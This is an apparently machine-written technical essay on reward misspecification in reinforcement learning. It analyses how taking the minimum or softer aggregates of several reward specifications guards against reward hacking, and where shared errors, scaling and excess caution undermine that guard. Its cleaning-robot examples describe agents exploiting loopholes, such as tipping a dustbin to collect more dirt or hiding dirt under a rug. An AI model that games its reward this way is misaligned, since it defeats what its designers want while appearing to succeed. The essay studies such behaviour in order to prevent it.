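# Combining several reward specifications by pessimistic aggregation, and the independence it assumes

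## Why one reward specification fails and why several might help

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, searches for behaviour that earns as much numerical reward as possible. Often a person or a language model writes the formula that determines the reward for a task. This formula is called a reward specification, and it is meant to state what its author wants. Specifications are usually a little wrong, and an agent that searches hard enough tends to settle on behaviour that they score wrongly. One proposed remedy, pessimistic aggregation, is to collect several specifications of the same task and rate each behaviour by the lowest score, or nearly the lowest, that any of them gives it. Another is to treat the specifications as evidence of what their authors meant. Both work well only if the authors make different mistakes.

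### The basic terms

A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of an environment, the actions an agent can take, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. A policy assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that occur. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with later rewards discounted. The value of a policy is its expected return, and optimisation is the search for a policy of high value.

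Much of the theory assumes a reward that is linear in features, which are measurable quantities such as minutes spent on grass. The specification gives each feature a weight, and the return of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum w · φ(ξ), where w lists the weights and φ(ξ) lists the feature totals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses rewards of this form.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, for any reward function, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. A reward that is too high by a fraction of a point therefore does little harm in a state the agent passes through once, but a great deal in a state where it can stay for a long time.

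The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. The agent cannot observe it, and the designer usually cannot write it down. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as the specified reward minus the true reward for a given state and action, and describes reward hacking as occurring where this gap is large and positive. A loophole is a behaviour that a specification scores well above its true reward. The sign of the gap matters because optimisation pushes the agent towards behaviours the specification overrates, whereas underrating a behaviour makes the agent miss a good opportunity.

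### A cleaning robot with one flaw in its pay

In a footnote in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that if we measure a cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again.

Suppose a cleaning robot works a 100-minute shift in a room with ten units of dirt on the floor and a thousand more in a dustbin. Each minute, it can suck one unit into its bag, push one unit under the rug, tip over the dustbin, or wait. The householder wants less dirt in the room, so the true return is the number of units the robot bags minus the number it tips out. Pushing dirt under the rug adds nothing to the return.

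Author A's formula gives one point for each unit collected. A intends the robot to collect the ten units and then wait, which scores 10 points and has a true return of 10. The formula matches the true return for every policy that leaves the dustbin upright, so testing in a room without a dustbin would never reveal the mistake. With the dustbin there, the highest possible score is 99, which the robot gets by spending one minute tipping it over and 99 minutes collecting. The shift then ends with 911 units on the floor, up from ten at the start, and the true return is −901. A robot that did nothing would have had a true return of 0.

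A weak optimiser would probably have done fine. Tipping the dustbin takes a minute and earns no immediate reward, so an agent that keeps only immediately rewarded actions will clean up its ten units and stop. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in simulation that stronger agents can likewise do worse on the true reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments (road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game) and trained agents of different strength on them. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly once they passed some threshold. One traffic reward substituted high average speed for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it permanently on the ramp because merging slows down the more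 numerous cars on the main road.

The other four faulty rewards did not cause this problem, so an error in a specification is not always harmful. In the Atari game, for instance, a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible still led to good scores, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints.

Bad cases are hard to see in advance because the faulty reward usually looks fine. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between their faulty rewards and the true ones in most cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses such correlation to define reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves.

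### Omission and misvaluation

A's mistake is a misvaluation, because A accounts for dirt but scores it by the wrong quantity. An omission is something the designer never thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer who has thought of the vase can penalise breaking it, but a room contains a great many such things. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer designs a reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot later encounters lava.

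The line between the two is not sharp. Expressed as feature weights, A's formula lacks a negative weight on tipped dirt, which looks like an omission. Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three other groups, which are misweighting (the right concerns in the wrong proportion), ontological errors (a different quantity standing in for the same concept) and errors of scope (measuring over too small an area or too short a time). They class an epidemic reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error, though in the terms used here it is an omission. The distinction is still useful because several people can all overlook the same thing without having anything else in common.

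Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could be used to increase an included one. For any given level of utility, the person ends up below it if those minimums are low enough. The theorem requires the set of feasible states above any given level of utility to be closed and bounded, which in effect excludes worlds where gains on the included attributes can make up for unlimited losses on the others.

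How large an error in a reward specification must be to matter depends on the case. Skalse and colleagues give the example of cleaning a house with three rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, while the specification assigns 1 to each. The specification then never reverses the true order of two sets of rooms. But if the kitchen is truly worth 3, the specification wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, scoring them 2 and 1 when their true values are 2.5 and 3. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when every randomised policy is available, any two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one function is constant or both rank all policies alike. Ruling out every reversal is a strict test, because a reversal can exist without an optimiser reaching it.

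Sometimes it does arrive there, even after a very small error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which it has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it moves to a stepping stone with a reward of −1, then to a goal with a large reward M, then back to the common state. Suppose the specification also gives M/20 on the stepping stone to encourage progress, as designers who write rewards by hand commonly do. If leaving the common state takes a hundred steps on average, the full round earns about M/97 a step under the specification, while staying on the stepping stone earns M/20. An agent that maximises the specification therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, where its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest average the environment allows.

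### Three authors, one goal

Suppose two more people write rewards for the cleaning robot. Author B compares morning and evening photographs of the floor and gives one point for each unit decrease in visible dirt. Tipping the dustbin scores very badly under B's formula, but the formula also has a loophole, because the photographs don't show dirt under the rug.

Author C looks more careful than the other two. C awards one point for each unit in the bag at the end of the shift, deducts a hundredth of a point for each minute of work, and deducts ten points if the robot finishes away from its dock. The proportions come from *The Vacuum World*, a Lisp simulation whose performance measure awards 100 points for each piece of dirt and deducts 1 for each step and 1000 if the agent does not return home. That program scores the dirt inside the agent, so a robot would gain nothing by dumping its dust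 and collecting it again, a trick that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite as a standard example of reward hacking. But scoring the contents of the bag does not reduce the robot's incentive to take dirt from the dustbin.

| Routine | True return | A (units collected) | B (photographs) | C (bag, work, dock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect ten units, then wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Tip the dustbin, then collect | −901 | 99 | −901 | 98 |
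| Push ten units under the rug | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Wait all day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot acts on the lower of A's and B's scores. Collecting the ten units gets 10, the rug gets 0 and the dustbin gets −901. No other policy in the room beats 10, because any policy that tips the dustbin scores −901 or less under B, and without the dustbin A's score cannot exceed ten. The two flawed formulas therefore produce the right behaviour together. If A is paired with C instead, the robot chooses the dustbin, because the lower of its two scores is 98. Tipping the dustbin is then a shared loophole, a behaviour that every specification in the set overrates, and adding a hundred more authors like C would not change the result.

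A vase in the room would be worse still, since none of the three formulas has a term for it. If the quickest way to the last unit of dirt led through the vase, C would even score breaking it slightly higher than going around it, because C penalizes working time.

All three authors in the example use about the same units and give an idle robot zero. Real authors might not, and the lowest of several numbers means little until someone has set a common unit and zero point.

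A, B and C all describe one goal, a room with less dirt in it, whereas a designer with several goals, or several people to satisfy, must trade them off. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for making such trade-offs. The reward is a vector with one entry for each objective or stakeholder, and a utility function turns the vector into a single number. Some of these functions closely resemble pessimistic aggregation. The generalised Gini function, for example, sorts the stakeholders' utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight; if the lowest gets all the weight, the function becomes the minimum. But with several stakeholders, a low score means that someone loses out, and a compromise may be the best anyone can do. When A gives the dustbin routine 99 and B gives it −901, they are scoring the same fact, so at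 least one score is wrong, and the average of the two doesn't reflect what anyone wants.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested the first remedy, combining different proxies for the same informal objective by taking their average, minimum or quantiles. They added that some bad behaviours might affect all the rewards "in a correlated manner". The second remedy extends inverse reward design, which infers a probability distribution over the true reward from a written specification and the environment its author had in mind. Several specifications provide more evidence for this inference. For example, B's heavy penalty for tipped dirt is evidence about the true reward, while A may have included no such penalty only because A was picturing a room without a dustbin.

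Both remedies rely on the specifications' errors being independent given the true reward, so that knowing one specification's errors tells you nothing about another's. When errors are independent, a behaviour that one specification overrates will often get a more realistic score from another, and the minimum selects that score. Inference also benefits, because agreement among specifications that could easily have erred differently is good evidence. If the specifications all overrate a behaviour because of a shared error, the minimum is too high as well. Inference then counts one mistake several times and becomes more confident in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the assumption of independent, identically distributed errors among the limitations of their model, and leave systematic errors to later work.

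Even in the toy room, there is some reason to worry that specifications will share a mistake. A and C both reward dirt in the bag, and they need not have copied each other to do so. Russell and Norvig remark that we really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Anyone who writes a reward for a cleaning robot faces the same difficulty and can avoid it the same way, by measuring the dirt collected. Some do measure the floor instead. Lecture slides from Drake University list dirt cleaned in an eight-hour shift alongside a measure that gives one point per clean square per time step, minus one per move. Mistakes in general are common. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of 30 trained practitioners wrote rewards that failed to encode a simple task. Whether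 combining specifications helps depends on how often such mistakes coincide.

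## Taking the minimum: the guarantee, its condition and the choices that decide it

Suppose n authors have each written a reward specification for the same task. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of a policy π under specification i, and J*(π) its true expected return, which the designer cannot compute. The maximin rule scores each policy by m(π), the smallest of J₁(π) to Jₙ(π), and picks the policy π̂ with the highest score.

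### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee's only assumption is that, for every policy, at least one specification overrates it by no more than some amount e. This can be a different specification for each policy, and nobody has to know which one it is. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any policy π. By assumption, some specification i has Jᵢ(π) ≤ J*(π) + e.
2. Since m(π) is the smallest of the n values, m(π) ≤ Jᵢ(π).
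3. Hence m(π) ≤ J*(π) + e, so the minimum never exceeds the true return by more than e.
4. This applies to the chosen policy as well, which gives J*(π̂) ≥ m(π̂) − e.

The designer can compute m(π̂), so with an estimate of e they can put a lower bound of m(π̂) − e on the true return, which nobody can observe. This bound may be low, but if there is a good policy π° that no specification underrates by more than u, then m(π°) ≥ J*(π°) − u. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π° on m, its true return is at least J*(π°) − u − e.

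The assumption means that no loophole larger than e is shared by all the specifications. The proof does not depend on how many specifications there are or how their authors worked. Independent errors are a reason to expect that at least one specification scores each bad behaviour correctly, but working separately does not guarantee this, even for a hundred authors, and two authors who copied from each other might still satisfy the assumption. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the same condition for reward models learned from human preferences: taking the lowest score helps as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward.

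If the true reward is among the specifications, the assumption holds with e = 0. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this version. It starts from one written reward and considers every reward function that has a given correlation with it under a reference policy. The agent maximises its return under the worst of these functions. If the true reward belongs to that set, the worst case gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, at least for policies that stay among the states and actions the reference policy visits. A set of three or ten handwritten formulas is unlikely to include one that is exactly right, but the guarantee does not require this. In the cleaning example, neither A nor B is the true reward.

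We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the assumption holds. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for panels of automated judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If we add any amount to the true quality of a response and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, A and C give the dustbin routine 99 and 98 points, and they could have given the same scores if tipping out the dustbin were good behaviour. Only outside information about the true reward, or a further assumption about the errors, can tell the two cases apart.

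The assumption also covers policies that exploit both A's loophole, the dustbin, and B's, the rug. For example, the robot could tip out the thousand units and then spend 99 minutes pushing dirt under the rug. The true return is −1000, but A gives 0 and B gives −901, so both overrate the policy, B by 99 points. Taken literally, the guaranteed return is then only 10 − 99 = −89. The designer can do better in this case, because the assumption only has to hold for policies that might be chosen. B's score rules out every policy that tips the dustbin, and A is exactly right about the rest, so e is 0 for the policies that remain.

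### The minimum as a weighted average

When the agent may randomise, the policy that maximises the minimum also maximises some fixed weighted average of the specifications. The lowest of n numbers equals their lowest possible weighted average, since all the weight can go on the lowest number. The maximin rule is therefore a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses weights w₁ to wₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. The minimax theorem for such games, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) puts it, lets "the max and the min" change places:

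max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢJᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢJᵢ(π)

The textbook version concerns a table of payoffs, where one player picks a row at random and the other picks a column at random. It carries over to Markov decision processes because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) states the result for any convex set of reward functions, and the weighted averages of n specifications form such a set.

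Let w* be the weights that attain the right-hand side, and v the common value of the two sides. The score of π̂ is v, and a weighted average of numbers is never below the smallest of them, so π̂ earns at least v under the weights w*. No policy earns more than v under those weights, so π̂ is optimal for the average that w* defines.

For the pair A and B, any average that gives B at least 8.9% of the weight makes collecting the ten units optimal. If B gets only 8%, the dustbin routine scores 19 and collecting scores 10.

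The minimum therefore protects against a shared loophole no better than a weighted average does. If every specification overrates a behaviour by more than e, then so does every weighted average of them, including the one that π̂ maximises. The converse also holds, by the minimax theorem applied to the errors Jᵢ − J*. If no policy, randomised or not, is a shared loophole larger than e, then some single weighted average overrates no policy by more than e. The designer could in principle have used that average alone. The minimum adds a way to pick weights without knowing the true reward, and those weights depend on the environment.

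Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) turn this into an algorithm in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their aim is fairness between competing objectives, but the mathematics is the same. They show that the best achievable weighted return is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, so a program can lower it step by step until the weights reach w*. Earlier, Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated learning from an expert as a repeated game and solved it with the multiplicative-weights algorithm. In each round, the agent finds a good policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight towards whatever that policy does badly on.

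Finding w* does not by itself give the maximin policy. Park and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, whose rewards under two specifications are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are one half each, so the actions' weighted averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. An agent that only maximises this average may take the first action every time, which earns nothing under the second specification. The maximin policy tosses a coin between the first two actions and earns an expected 1.5 a step under both. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about policies that are optimal for a worst-case belief. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, which brings the agent close to the coin toss.

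The example also shows why randomising matters. An agent that cannot randomise would choose (1, 1). No weighted average of the two specifications would select that action, because it averages 1 whatever the weights, while at least one of the other two actions averages 1.5 or more.

The equivalence covers only the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no single reward function can reproduce the whole maximin ranking of policies unless one specification gives the lowest value to every policy. For example, equal weights on A and B give the rug routine a score of 5 and waiting a score of 0, while the minimum gives both 0. Skalse and Abate think a reward function should get the full ranking right, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy.

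### Per step, per trajectory or on average

So far the minimum has applied to expected returns, after averaging over everything that might happen. A designer can also take the lowest return on each trajectory and average afterwards, or take the lowest reward at each step and add those up. For any policy,

expected sum of the lowest rewards ≤ expected lowest return ≤ lowest expected return

because choosing the harshest specification afresh at each step can only lower the total, and so can choosing it afresh on each trajectory.

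A smaller version of the cleaning room shows the gaps. Suppose the dustbin holds only 95 units and B photographs the floor every minute, so that B's score splits into steps. The robot in the last row chooses at random before each shift. With probability 2/21 it tips the dustbin and collects for the remaining 99 minutes, and otherwise it pushes the ten units under the rug.

| Routine | True return | A | B | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return | Sum of lowest rewards |
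|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect ten units, then wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tip the dustbin, then collect 99 | 4 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tip, collect 50, push 49 under the rug | −45 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −45 |
| Draw lots | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Drawing lots exploits the averaging. On any one shift, either A or B gives the right score, but over many shifts A's excess on the dustbin days makes up for the rug days, and B's excess on the rug days makes up for the dustbin days. The mixture is therefore a shared loophole, although neither behaviour is one by itself. Taking the minimum on each trajectory removes it. The third routine combines both behaviours within a single shift, and only taking the minimum at each step removes that loophole, because B gives the right score for the minute in which the dustbin goes over and A gives the right score for the minutes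 spent at the rug.

Taking the minimum at a finer level therefore makes the guarantee's assumption easier to satisfy. For the per-step version, it is enough that, for every action in every state, at least one specification overrates the reward by no more than a small amount. The permitted error adds up over the steps.

Good behaviour can also lose points. A and C reward the same task and differ only in timing. A rewards dirt as the robot collects it, while C rewards the contents of the bag at the end of the shift. Collecting ten units earns about 10 points under either one. But in each minute of collecting, the lower reward is C's penalty of 0.01 points for working, and in the last minute, when C rewards the contents of the bag, A gives nothing. The routine therefore scores −0.1 in total, less than the robot would get for staying in its dock all day.

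Gadot and colleagues describe this excess of caution in general terms. With a per-step minimum, the worst case can combine one specification's reward in one state with another's in the next, so the minimum protects against every such combination as well as the n original specifications. They prove that the standard step-by-step method for robust planning solves the problem for this expanded set, which can be far larger than the original when there are many states. They warn that a self-driving car trained this way might become too cautious to approach its destination.

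### Scale and zero point

Multiplying all of a specification's scores by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how that specification ranks policies. But when the scores go into a minimum, either change can affect which policy has the highest minimum score. For example, B might award ten points per unit instead of one, or it might count how many of the 105 units in the room are out of sight in the evening photograph, which adds 95 to every score.

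| Routine | Lowest of A and B as written | With B at ten points a unit | With B counting dirt out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect ten units, then wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tip the dustbin, then collect 99 | 4 | 40 | 99 |

Either change makes the robot prefer the dustbin. In the original room, with a thousand units in the dustbin, B's score for tipping is negative, so no change of scale could make it attractive, but a change of zero point could. If B counts the units out of sight in that room, the dustbin routine gets 99 from both authors and wins, with a true return of −901. B's formula still ranks that routine far below the others, but it now overrates every routine by 1000 points, so the guarantee no longer applies.

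An average is less delicate here. If someone adds a constant to one specification, every policy's average moves by the same amount and the choice stays the same. (Changing the scale does alter an average, because it changes how much weight the specification carries.)

The designer needs to put the rewards on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab subtract one constant from each judge's scores and divide by another, fitting both constants on data kept separate from the search and the final evaluation. They caution that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding or averaging them across judges. Liu and colleagues give all the candidate rewards the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The particular values do not affect the optimal policy, as long as every candidate shares them. However, this normalisation does not constrain rewards for states and actions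 that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

The natural choice for the zero point is a default behaviour that every specification scores as 0, so that all other scores measure improvement over it. Since the default has a minimum of 0, the chosen policy has a minimum of at least 0, and by the guarantee its true return is at most e below the default's. The drawback is that the agent leaves the default only for a policy that scores at least 0 under every specification.

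The choice of default therefore affects what the minimum guarantees. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), a study of rules for deciding whom to treat, shows that the maximin rule minimizes the worst-case loss compared with treating nobody if leaving someone untreated always counts as 0, but compared with treating everybody if the utilities of not treating mirror those of treating. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which trains language models on human preferences, takes its default from the data. For each prompt, it subtracts from each ensemble member's score that member's average on responses outside its own training subset, before taking the lowest result.

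### A comparison of planning methods

In an appendix to their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several of these options. They sampled candidate rewards from a probability distribution they had inferred from a single written specification. The robot crossed a grid of terrain types that included lava, which was absent from the training environment, and chose its route by the worst of the sampled rewards.

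The paper first uses an example with two actions to show why the zero point matters. Subtracting the second action's features from both gives the second action a score of 0 under every candidate. The robot then takes the second action unless every candidate scores the first higher. Subtracting the first action's features instead biases the robot towards the first action. The paper calls this behaviour clearly undesirable, because a feature's zero point is usually an arbitrary result of how someone encoded it.

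Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared three zero points. The first gave the robot's initial state a score of 0 under every candidate, which encourages the robot to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely. The second gave a score of 0 to the average features the robot would collect by following the written reward in the training environment, so when in doubt it tries to reproduce what it would have done there. The third adjusted each candidate for the total reward available over all possible trajectories. The second worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a familiar kind of route, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

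Granularity made a bigger difference than anything else they varied. Taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over a whole trajectory. They hypothesize that this is because a per-step minimum can use low ratings from different samples for different types of terrain, while a trajectory minimum needs one sample that captures the worst case for every type at once.

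This was a preliminary comparison on small maps, run to select a planning method for the main experiment, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Five written specifications are also not samples from a distribution. The explanation still carries over fairly well, because a per-step minimum does not require any one author to have been right about both the dustbin and the rug. However, the trouble between A and C had little chance to arise on the grid, since all the candidates there assigned reward for terrain as the robot crossed it.

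### When the best action depends on past reward

The level at which the minimum is taken also affects what the agent has to remember. The lowest reward at each step is an ordinary reward function, so any standard algorithm can maximise it, and the best action depends only on the current state. For the lowest expected return, Gadot and colleagues prove that a policy with fixed action probabilities in each state does as well as any policy with memory. Skalse and Abate suggest that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, but with this version of the minimum, suitable randomisation between actions can replace that memory.

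When the minimum is taken over the return of each trajectory, an agent may need to remember the rewards it has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two steps. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. In the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other one and finish with (4, 4) every time, for a minimum of 4. An agent that looks only at the current state chooses the wrong reward half the time, so its minimum averages 2. More reward under the specification that is already ahead doesn't raise the minimum, so the value of an action depends on which specification has the lower return so far.

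The usual remedy is to include the reward received so far in the state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that with discounting the agent also has to know the time step, because a reward counts for less the later it comes. Even then, an agent that learns by averaging can choose the wrong option. A gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 4) averages (2, 2), which has a higher minimum than a certain (1, 1), but each outcome of the gamble has a minimum of 0. They tested a similar case with a different non-linear utility, in which one option was worth 9 per episode but looked like 5 after averaging, while the other was worth 7. In all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, the agent settled on the option worth 7.

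Vamplew and Foale add a consequence for agents already in use. An agent that has finished learning can ordinarily follow its policy without a reward signal, but if the policy depends on accumulated reward, somebody has to keep supplying the rewards after deployment. This is easy in a video game. For a robot that folds clothes or opens doors, the reward may come from thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or accelerometers that exist only in the laboratory. In simulation, the reward may use internal variables that no physical sensor can measure. Writing the reward as a formula does not avoid the difficulty, because the agent still needs the formula's inputs. A cleaning robot that takes the lower of A's and B's totals for each shift may need B's camera in every house. The exceptions Vamplew and Foale mention include fully deterministic environments, where the accumulated reward may be the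 same every time the agent reaches a given state.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions in place of the actual rewards after deployment. But this can change which policy is best. They extend their example with a safe route that gives rewards of (3, 3). An agent that sees its actual rewards should ignore the safe route and earn 4. A reward model would predict the average reward of (2, 2) for the first step, so an agent relying on it could not tell which specification was behind. Its average would fall back to 2, making the safe route better. They therefore advise designers who know that the rewards will be unavailable after deployment to train the policy on the model's predictions from the start.

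## Between the minimum and the average: softer rules and the price of caution

Rating a behaviour by its lowest score lets a single specification rule it out, even a badly written one. Suppose a cleaning robot can collect ten units of dirt from under a sofa, and four of five authors' formulas give it 10 points for this. The fifth author worried about the robot getting stuck, so that formula also gives 10 points but deducts 30 when the robot leaves the camera's view, as it does under the sofa. The minimum score is therefore −20, and the robot stays in its dock.

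Collecting more specifications makes this worse, because the lowest of a set of numbers can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. If each specification has an independent 5% chance of wrongly penalising a useful act, the act avoids every penalty 77% of the time with five specifications and 36% with twenty. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, say that with enough objectives and cautious enough tuning, an agent might never act at all, which they call "decision paralysis". They add that this could be useful, since it may be a good moment to ask a person.

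Caution also makes an agent avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot would avoid lava but also "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". The training environment gives no information about the value of either one, so some of the candidate rewards will rate the gold badly, and the robot plans for the worst of them. They expect that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. A written formula that doesn't mention gold, however, gives it zero reward, so a robot with five such formulas is indifferent to it. The robot will avoid the gold only if one of the formulas penalises something that comes with it, such as going under the sofa.

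Experiments with learned reward models suggest that the best amount of caution depends on how bad the reward scores are. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) have a language model write many answers to a question, then pick the one with the highest reward score minus a multiple of the score's uncertainty. They criticise an earlier method, which keeps the selected answers close to the typical ones overall, for blocking better answers that are slightly unusual. On school mathematics problems, picking from 512 answers by reward score alone was right 71.2% of the time. Giving the uncertainty a weight of 0.8 raised this to 81.0%, and picking by lowest uncertainty alone gave 79.8%. On a set of unfamiliar reasoning tasks, the reward score alone was right only 1.7% of the time, combining the two was right 11.0% of the time, and uncertainty alone was right 22.1% of the time.

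### The rules and what they assume

Let r₁ to rₙ be the scores that n specifications give one behaviour, in a common unit and with waiting scored as zero. The lowest score is r₍₁₎, the next lowest is r₍₂₎, and so on. The mean is μ, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | Errors in the two directions cancel out |
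| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | μ − cσ | Disagreement is a sign of error |
| Average of the worst m scores (conditional value at risk) | (r₍₁₎ + … + r₍ₘ₎)/m | Low scores are the ones to believe, but no single one should decide |
| k-th lowest score | r₍ₖ₎ | Fewer than k specifications condemn a good act, and at least k see through a bad one |
| Median | the middle score | Most specifications are about right |
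| Trimmed mean | the mean without the t highest and t lowest scores | At most t specifications are far off in either direction |
| Soft minimum | −b log[(exp(−r₁/b) + … + exp(−rₙ/b))/n] | The lower a score is, the more weight it deserves |

Taking the mean of the candidate rewards involves no caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a set of candidates is the same as planning with their average, so uncertainty does not affect the agent's behaviour.

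Subtracting a multiple c of the standard deviation σ penalises disagreement in either direction. If four specifications give 10, σ is 12 whether the fifth gives −20 or 40. With c = 1, raising the fifth score from 10 to 40 therefore lowers the result from 10 to 4. That makes sense if a lone high score usually means a loophole, but a designer should know the rule does this.

If at least k specifications do not overrate the behaviour by more than some tolerance, the k-th lowest score is at most the true return plus that tolerance. The minimum needs only one such specification for the same guarantee, but with the k-th lowest score, up to k − 1 specifications can score a good act too low without blocking it.

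As a rough illustration, suppose each of five specifications has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a given good act and a 20% chance of overrating a given bad one, all independently. The minimum blocks the good act 23% of the time and lets the bad one through 0.03% of the time. For the second-lowest score the figures are 2.3% and 0.7%, and for the median they are 0.1% and 5.8%. Moving from the minimum to the second-lowest score therefore removes most of the false vetoes and adds less than one percentage point to the chance that the bad act gets through. But an optimiser searches through a great many bad acts, so the chance that at least one gets through is higher than these single-act figures.

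### Five specifications and three behaviours

Suppose the first two of the five authors count the dirt collected, and the other three measure the dirt left on the floor. The fifth also deducts 30 points for leaving the camera's view. The robot has three options besides waiting:

- It can clean under the sofa, which has a true return of 10. The scores are 10, 10, 10, 10 and −20.
- It can tip 70 units out of a dustbin and collect 50 of them, for a true return of −20. The scores are 50, 50, −20, −20 and −20, so two of the five specifications have this loophole.
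- It can collect twelve units in the open by a route that breaks a vase. The vase is worth 50 points to the householder, so the true return is −38, but none of the formulas mentions it and all five give 12.

| Rule | Sofa | Dustbin | Vase | Choice if there is no vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −20 | −20 | 12 | Wait |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 12 | Dustbin |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −8 | −26.3 | 12 | Wait |
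| Mean minus a quarter of a standard deviation | 1 | −0.6 | 12 | Sofa |
| Average of the worst two | −5 | −20 | 12 | Wait |
| Average of the worst four | 2.5 | −2.5 | 12 | Sofa |
| Second lowest | 10 | −20 | 12 | Sofa |
| Median | 10 | −20 | 12 | Sofa |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 10 | 3.3 | 12 | Sofa |
| Soft minimum, b = 10 | −5.7 | −14.9 | 12 | Wait |
| Soft minimum, b = 50 | 2.4 | −2.1 | 12 | Sofa |

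Without the vase, several rules select the right behaviour where both the minimum and the mean fail, but some do so only at certain settings. The soft minimum selects the sofa only if b is between about 22 and 121, and the standard deviation rule only if c is between about 0.18 and 0.33. These ranges change with the scores, and a designer who does not already know which behaviours are good has no obvious way to find them.

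If the fifth author had deducted 100 points instead of 30, the sofa's mean would be −10. The soft minimum, the average of the worst scores, and the mean minus some standard deviations never exceed the mean, so no setting of these rules would send the robot under the sofa. The second-lowest score, the median and the trimmed mean would stay at 10, because they ignore how extreme an outlier is. However, they can fail when enough specifications share a flaw. If a third specification shared the dustbin loophole, the median would rise from −20 to 50 and the trimmed mean from 3.3 to 26.7, though the second-lowest score would still be −20.

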